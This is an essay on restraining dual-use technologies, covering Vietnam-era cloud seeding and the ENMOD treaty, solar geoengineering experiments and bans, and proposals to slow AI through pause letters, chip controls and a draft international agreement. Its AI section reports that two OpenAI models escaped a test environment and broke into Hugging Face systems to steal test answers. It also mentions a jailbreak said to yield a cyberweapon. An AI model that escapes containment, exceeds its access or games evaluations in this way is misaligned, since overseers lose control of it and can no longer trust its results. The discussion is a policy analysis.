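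Many cryptographers object that criminals and foreign spies could use the same way in. A 1994 law already required American telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. In 2024, the US government found that Chinese hackers had broken into several of those companies and reached some of the wiretapping systems. That December, American cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps.

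## Weather and climate modification: a banned weapon and a contested field of research

Civilian researchers first developed weather modification, and the armed forces then used it in war. In cryptography, by contrast, the US government tried to keep a military technique from spreading to civilians. A 1977 treaty bans hostile uses of weather modification but explicitly protects peaceful ones, so it does little to settle the current dispute about solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

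### Rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Cloud seeding dates from experiments at General Electric in 1946. Many clouds contain droplets that stay liquid below freezing. Silver iodide particles make these droplets freeze, which releases heat. The warmed air rises faster and draws in more moist air from below. The cloud then grows and may drop more rain, but seeding cannot produce rain from a clear sky.

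In 1966 Pentagon researchers proposed using cloud seeding to turn North Vietnam's supply roads to mud. They seeded 56 clouds over Laos that October and judged that more than 85 per cent responded. The full programme, best known as Operation Popeye, began on 20 March 1967 and aimed at lengthening the rainy season. Aircraft based in Thailand flew 2,602 missions over Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. These details come from a secret briefing in March 1974, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations published in *Weather Modification* (1974).

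Military analysts estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. Dennis Doolin, a Defense Department official at the briefing, doubted that anyone on the ground would notice 23 inches of rain instead of 21. Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 supply movements a week at the beginning of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon arrives in those months anyway, and one of the two sharpest falls in June came during a typhoon. The officer giving the briefing called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable". The historian John Prados, in The VVA Veteran's *Mucking It Up on the Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2023), writes that the Vietnamese laid logs over the mud and that the trail never closed.

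The columnist Jack Anderson revealed the programme in March 1971. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, denied the story and told the Senate in April 1972 that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. The *New York Times* published a detailed report by Seymour Hersh on 3 July 1972, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*. In January 1974 Laird wrote to correct his statement to the Senate, saying he had only just learned of the 1967 and 1968 flights over North Vietnam.

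The last mission took place two days after Hersh's report. Prados adds that the State Department had approved Popeye on the understanding that it would end if it became legally or politically controversial. The report may therefore have stopped the programme, but the timing is only suggestive because American forces were leaving Vietnam anyway.

### What the 1977 convention added

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978, six years after Popeye's last flight. It therefore could not have ended the Vietnam-era weather programmes, although Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog says that treaties did.

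The US Senate had wanted a broader treaty, and in July 1973 it voted 82 to 10 for a ban on all environmental modification as a weapon, including research directed towards it. The State Department favoured banning every hostile use, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits. The defence secretary's office proposed banning only techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects. Guhin, in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a 1974 paper for the White House, warned that critics could say this proposal ruled out "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". President Gerald Ford nevertheless chose the proposal as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974).

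The final text, the *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1977) of such techniques, forbids hostile modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a way of damaging another member. Any one of the three is enough, and the negotiators defined them in an accompanying note:

- Widespread: covering several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting: continuing for months, or about a season.
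- Severe: seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, resources or other assets.

It is unclear whether these terms would have covered Popeye. In ideal conditions its crews could create a storm 20 miles across, covering about 800 square kilometres and therefore "widespread", but the effect normally lasted about half an hour. The negotiators' note also lists changes in rainfall among the effects they expected to cross the threshold whenever caused for hostile purposes. The treaty therefore seems to forbid more rainmaking than Ford's officials had intended, though a government could still argue that a muddy road is not "destruction, damage or injury".

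Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the ENMOD Convention has no inspectors and leaves complaints to the UN Security Council. Members have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross fact sheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). Jarose (2024), in *A Sleeping Giant?*, counts 78 members and notes that many scholars consider the treaty toothless because no government has developed the artificial earthquakes and hurricanes it seems to be about. Jarose thinks it could also restrain simpler methods of destruction. For example, the 1992 conference agreed that spraying herbicides could violate it.

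The treaty mainly turned a policy that any later president could have reversed into a legal duty, and bound the Soviet Union as well. American officials had reasonably good evidence that the Soviet military was secretly working on ways to clear fog and cloud. But neither side had to give up much. Guhin thought the case for keeping even rain and fog as weapons was weak, because a commander would need suitable clouds in the right place at the right moment. It is therefore hard to credit the treaty with restraining anyone who had a strong reason to continue.

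The convention did avoid harming civilian work, which would have been difficult to separate from military work. In fiscal year 1974 the Defense Department was only one of seven federal agencies doing research on weather modification, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The law professor Howard Taubenfeld told the Senate that the same cloud studies and seeding methods served civilian and military purposes, and that Soviet soldiers fired the rockets in a civilian programme to prevent hail. The convention does not restrict research, provides that it shall not hinder peaceful uses, and calls for members to share what they learn. *Environmental modification ban faithfully observed, states parties declare* reports that the members later declared that the convention had not held back their technological development.

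The treaty's parties were judging their own agreement, but civilian cloud seeding has continued. China, the United Arab Emirates and several western US states, including Utah and Idaho, still use it to try to increase rain or snow. Estimates of the increase range from zero to about 20 per cent.

Taubenfeld also saw a danger that a weapons ban would not address. A country might improve its own weather for peaceful reasons and harm its neighbours, who would care little about its motives. Solar geoengineering raises the same problem on a planetary scale.

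### What an outdoor experiment could show

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread reflective particles about 20 kilometres up. Volcanoes are good evidence that this would cool the Earth. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered global temperatures by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. But the particles could also shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer. If people used them for decades and then stopped abruptly, the suppressed warming would return within a few years.

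Computer models of these effects depend on details that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A team at Harvard designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to measure some of them. A balloon with propellers would release up to about two kilograms of a powder such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, in a plume roughly a kilometre long. The balloon would then fly back through the plume to record how the particles clumped together, scattered light and reacted with the air.

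The release was so small that it posed almost no physical danger, but it was also too small to show what would happen to rainfall or crops. Scientists could observe those effects directly only by cooling the planet for years, which would amount to using the technology. Much of the opposition therefore concerned what the experiment might lead to. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says the subject was long taboo because people saw it as a way to discourage cuts in emissions.

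### How SCoPEx ended without a ban

The nearest thing to an international moratorium was already in place. In October 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting species and habitats, adopted a decision against geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. The decision was to apply until there was an adequate scientific basis for such projects and governments had properly considered the risks. It exempted small studies in a controlled setting.

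This decision only "invites" governments to consider the guidance, so ignoring it does not break the treaty, although journalists often call it a ban. The United States has never joined the treaty. The decision may still have discouraged cautious funders and universities, but it would have been a poor basis for a lawsuit against SCoPEx.

The Harvard team planned its first flight for June 2021, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The flight would only have tested the balloon and its equipment, without releasing particles. In February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for it to be cancelled. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology carried catastrophic risks. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew at the end of March. Harvard's own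 advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted the Swedish public.

In the same month, the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on solar geoengineering research over five years. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended. No regulator had prohibited the experiment, but its opponents succeeded because it needed a launch site and its host was unwilling to defend it.

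A few weeks after Harvard's announcement, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed sea-salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study a method of brightening clouds over the ocean. The city stopped the work, and in June its council voted unanimously not to let it resume, although consultants hired by the city had found no measurable health risk.

### State bans and new funders

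American states passed binding bans, starting with Tennessee in 2024, followed by Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Florida's law makes it a crime to release any substance into the air to change the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of $100,000. Some supporters of these laws believe the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that the trails behind aircraft are evidence of secret spraying.

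These laws cover cloud seeding as well as solar geoengineering and make no exception for small experiments. But a state can enforce them only within its borders, and particles released into the stratosphere elsewhere would spread around the world. The laws have probably prevented very little solar geoengineering so far, because the main research groups were not based in these states.

Meanwhile, private companies entered the field. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, went to Mexico and launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide without asking permission. The Mexican government then announced that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust is a more serious enterprise. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

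Public money has come mainly from Britain. In 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds unusually risky projects, announced about £57 million for 21 studies of ways to cool the climate, a few of which involve small outdoor experiments. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026, organised by the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy.

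### Non-use or more research

A group of academics launched a campaign in 2022 for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, and hundreds of researchers have signed. Governments that joined would promise never to deploy the technology, and would ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and stop funding its development. The campaigners argue that no institution could decide fairly on a temperature for the whole world, and that the hope of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. African environment ministers supported the idea in 2023, but governments at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up a group of experts on the subject.

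Other scientists want much more research. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could use aerosol injection responsibly or should rule it out, and proposes 45 research activities to find out. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that specially made particles could help scientists build the measuring tools that any decision would need. One scientist told a meeting in New York in September that the technology should be a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

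The two sides disagree most about whether research would make deployment more likely. Studies could count against the technology, for example by showing that a promising particle destroys ozone. But the campaigners' worry is more convincing for Stardust than for a university measuring a plume, because Stardust hopes to sell particles to governments.

Supporters of research also argue that the world should be ready in case someone acts alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the climate. If so, this argument for research is weaker, and a non-use agreement would need to bind fewer countries, though those few might still be hard to persuade. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, observes that governments and companies increasingly treat these technologies as a source of strategic advantage.

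### Did opposition stop the field or move it?

Opponents stopped particular experiments, but the field as a whole has grown. Stardust began in 2023, after the Swedish cancellation, but that timing doesn't show that opponents drove the work from universities to companies. There is no clear evidence that its investors would otherwise have supported Harvard or stayed away. Warming is a more likely cause of the new interest. The UN now acknowledges that keeping warming to 1.5 degrees is out of reach, and Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy told Heatmap that existing efforts could no longer lead to a safe climate.

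The opposition probably had more effect on who does the experiments than on how much money the field receives. The SCoPEx team published its plans and submitted them to an independent committee, which gave critics time to organise. A private company can keep its plans confidential until it needs a permit or a customer. The campaigners who defeated SCoPEx also want to ban private experiments, but without a binding agreement they have to persuade each host or government separately.

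## Artificial intelligence: proposals to slow a general-purpose field

Solar geoengineering has one purpose, so a government that banned it would give up little else. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to restrict because developers train one general model that people then use for many tasks. In November 2026 the American company OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models, which also write and program, had designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. Days later its rival Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

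The useful and harmful abilities of AI models are hard to separate, since a model that can find a flaw in a program can help people repair it or exploit it. Halting work on stronger models would therefore delay better medicines and software as well as more effective cyberattacks.

### From a six-month pause to a call for prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

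No leading company paused. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-4's successor, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but governments could also have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, and a pause would have cost much less then. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in a record-breaking stock market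 debut (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), so many more people would now lose money if the company paused. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because the case for a pause became stronger as a pause became more expensive.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described it in its newsletter.

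Meanwhile, the companies weakened their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed in a policy to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, months before Amodei concluded that AI was advancing too fast. That November, critics cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

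### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident alarmed people inside and outside the industry (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

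About 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, then signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors and each generation helps to produce the next one faster. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing this process.

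The signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the people he had spoken to wanted the option to pause but did not want a pause. In 1974, by contrast, the biologists who signed the Berg letter asked for an immediate halt to two types of experiment, including experiments of their own.

The signers explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed but also wanted the companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

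### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation between rivals difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

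Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Critics of the Asilomar conference had similarly complained that scientists were judging their own work. The complaint is stronger against AI companies, because their leaders have much more money at stake than the biologists did.

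The second essay, published on 30 November, asks for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, along with two measures that would directly limit speed:

- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to help develop the next.
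- The government could block the training or release of a model.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, supports both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to improve the industry by leading it also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

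The waiting period is the most specific part of the plan. If each model helped build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26. Training time would lower that number, but 14 days is still a weak limit on the process that worries Amodei most. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes the gap between his recommendation and his company's practice to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

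Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The postponement of at least six weeks is a small but real sacrifice by one company, and more than any leading company is known to have done in response to the 2023 letter.

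### The response in Washington

By early December, 11 weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. In September, Basu (2026) had judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year. The second essay met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. President Trump had already told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

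David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of audits and evaluators but small firms cannot, particularly those that make many custom models for businesses.

Sacks's objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but it is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which he describes as applying only to the few companies training the most powerful ones. Exempting small models would leave another danger, though, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of his plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

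### Chips as a scarce and countable input

Amodei's plan depends on evaluators inside companies that agree to admit them. Most proposals to limit unwilling companies and countries rely on controlling chips.

Developers train a model by using specialised chips to process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust billions of numbers called weights. A frontier model needs thousands of these chips, which inspectors could count much as they count uranium. The chips are scarce because few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The finished chips are also expensive and have serial numbers, and a large data centre uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

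The usual measure of training is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, report that the computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years. They prefer a limit based on operations to one based on tests of a model's abilities. Tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, and they require a model that is at least partly trained, whereas officials can calculate the number of operations before training starts.

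Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" made of several controls. Manufacturers could build chips that block training beyond a set amount or stop working when a licence expires. Governments could limit chip production, keep a worldwide register of chips and require sellers to check their customers. The researchers acknowledge that some of these measures, especially the changes to hardware, are not ready.

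Regulators can tell from the number of chips how much training someone could do, but not what the training is for. The same chips could train a model that forecasts the weather or one that writes malicious software, so a limit on chips restricts both.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, a company elsewhere might catch up in a couple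 of years.

The draft has four main parts:

- Training: nobody could use more than $10^{24}$ operations to train a model. Anyone using between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need permission and monitoring, and smaller projects would be free of both.
- Chips: governments would find existing chips, track new ones and keep every large group of them in monitored facilities. Elsewhere, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.
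- Research: members would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Enforcement: members would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

People could keep using existing models, but the computation used to train new ones would be strictly limited. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, four times the maximum. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

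The limit of 16 chips makes sense alongside the limits on training, because someone with a small hidden group of chips could exceed the monitored threshold but could not quickly pass the absolute limit. If an H100 completes $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, about half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them would reach the threshold of $10^{22}$ operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the limit of $10^{24}$.

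Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, at least at first, to check whether they were being used to train new models or only to run old ones. Scher and colleagues accept that this could expose secrets. Governments would also search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and informants. The nuclear treaty also relies on counting material, but it lets its members do nearly all kinds of research.

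### Why the draft also limits research

Chips are only one reason that models improve. Researchers also find better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to a model that initially needs $10^{24}$ operations.

| Years of better algorithms | Operations needed for the same ability | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
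|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 years |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 8 months |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 11 weeks |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 4 weeks |
| 4 | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the same model would need fewer than $10^{22}$ operations, so anyone could train it without permission. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could keep lowering the limits. But each reduction would extend the controls to smaller groups of chips, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it wrong in any case.

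Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress in one step. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

Scher and colleagues think limits on research are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, which is few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

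The research ban is likely to be the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and a researcher can test some improvements on a few machines. The draft would protect narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, but its drafters concede that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. Much research on efficient algorithms makes models cheaper to run, but the same discoveries could also be used to build stronger models, so an official could not easily permit the first use while forbidding the second.

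One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. Its drafters wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If members let companies keep using such models for research, the table could understate the rate of improvement. Amodei's waiting period limits this use of a model only briefly.

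### What chip export controls have achieved

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The main aim is to preserve an American advantage, not to slow AI everywhere, but the policy is the best available test of whether governments can control chips.

The restrictions have hindered Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Even so, DeepSeek trained an impressive model that year on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the original rules. The United States banned further sales of the H800 in 2023, after Chinese companies had bought many.

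Smuggling has weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. The policy has also changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer. That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

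Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months, similar to the six months that Scher and colleagues expected an American pause to gain. The gap would probably be smaller without the controls, but nobody can say by how much. Chinese developers can also narrow it by distillation, which means training their own models on an American model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. The gap between the best models also understates the controls' effect, because a company short of chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers even if its best model is good.

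This record is discouraging for the much stricter draft agreement. At the speed assumed above, 140,000 H100s working together would reach the agreement's absolute training limit in about two hours. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and insist on finding existing chips, because the danger depends on the number that escape monitoring, not their share of the total. But an agreement would have one important advantage over export controls. China has little reason to stop smugglers who evade American rules, but it would have a reason if it wanted the limit to hold.

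### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies already practise targeted restraint by controlling who can use a model and for what. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

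Staged access keeps most of the benefits. A programmer can use Fable for ordinary work, while a security team can ask Mythos to look for flaws that Fable's safeguards might stop it from discussing. But the public model still has the dangerous ability, and a user may be able to get around its safeguards with a carefully written request, known as a jailbreak.

A dispute about a jailbreak led the United States to use export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) describes the conflicting accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or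 withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on Fable at the end of June. Anthropic agreed to show future models to the government before release.

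The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, explains why the order was so blunt. Officials enforce ordinary export controls by tracking serial numbers and inspecting the sites where buyers keep the goods. A model that people use over the internet has no goods to track and no site to inspect. Users can disguise their location, and an American can pass its answers to anyone. Chips are much easier to control than access to the models trained on them.

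Staged access also does little about loss of control. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so no restriction on customers would have stopped that model. Staged access doesn't slow development either, because a company can use its strongest model to build the next one before the public has access to it. It is a reasonable way to reduce misuse, but the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about a different problem.

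### The case against slowing down

The harm from slowing AI depends on what it would otherwise have achieved. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, a halt lasting decades would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. People could still use existing models under the draft agreement, which reduces the loss, but those models have not cured most diseases.

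Scher and colleagues answer that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. This is a strong argument for delay if the estimate is roughly right and the extra time would reduce the risk, but neither is certain. The estimates are informed guesses about something that has never happened, and Scher and colleagues doubt that a five-year pause would be enough to solve the technical problems.

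A second objection is that slowing down could let rivals get ahead. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports bills that would tighten controls on chips. The American lead of six or seven months suggests that the United States could wait as long as he proposes without losing it, especially if better controls widened the lead. The United States would lose its lead if it halted alone for a long time. Barnett and colleagues would expect any such halt to fail because AI offers too large an advantage. But their argument is weaker against an agreement that included China and let each government check what the other was doing.

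An agreement could also fail suddenly. The draft leaves the chips in existence, because destroying them would sacrifice many of the benefits people get from current models. A country that left the agreement could therefore start training a forbidden model at once, without spending years building factories and data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give other governments little time to react.

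Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison supports choosing their plan over having no rules, but it gives less support for choosing it over moderate regulation, such as Amodei's, which would need much less surveillance.

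### Licensing, secrecy and the US Constitution

Even if American politicians agreed to slow AI, the law would limit how they could do it. The June order on Fable relied on technology export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that these rules fit badly, because they cover the release of technology such as source code, and someone who sends a question to a model never sees its code or weights. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The rules also exempt widely available software, to protect free access to information. On 23 June, one company sued over the order, arguing in part that a model's answers are information the government cannot block.

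Rozenshtein thinks that the government had a plausible legal basis for at least part of the order, but that Congress should create a licensing system with clear standards if officials are going to switch models on and off. Such a system would probably be easiest to defend legally if it regulated training. The government already licenses other hazardous activities, such as running a nuclear reactor, and training a model on thousands of chips is more than speech.

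Limits on publishing research would face much greater legal obstacles. They would raise the same free-speech objection as the *Bernstein* case, which ended without a lasting ruling. Officials also could not classify a private company's discoveries under ordinary rules, which cover only information that the government owns or controls. To allow that, Congress would have to pass something like the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act.

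The courts have never settled whether the Atomic Energy Act is constitutional when applied to private citizens. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

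An international agreement would not avoid the problem. American lawyers have generally accepted since the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *Reid v. Covert* that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. If the United States joined the draft agreement, the agreement's limits on chips and training would probably survive a constitutional challenge more easily than a ban on publishing a better algorithm.

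## How mixed uses affect whether a limit can be checked

Inspectors can count a country's AI chips, but the count doesn't show what the chips are used for. Negotiators have faced similar problems with rockets, satellites and chemical plants. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, compares attempts to limit weapons since the Industrial Revolution. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments limit some weapons and not others. The paper argues that much depends on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used in both the military and the civilian economy (integration).

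### Detection and disclosure

Under an arms agreement, each government needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but neither wants to reveal secrets that would help the other in a war. If the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. If the technology has many uses, closer inspection exposes more secrets.

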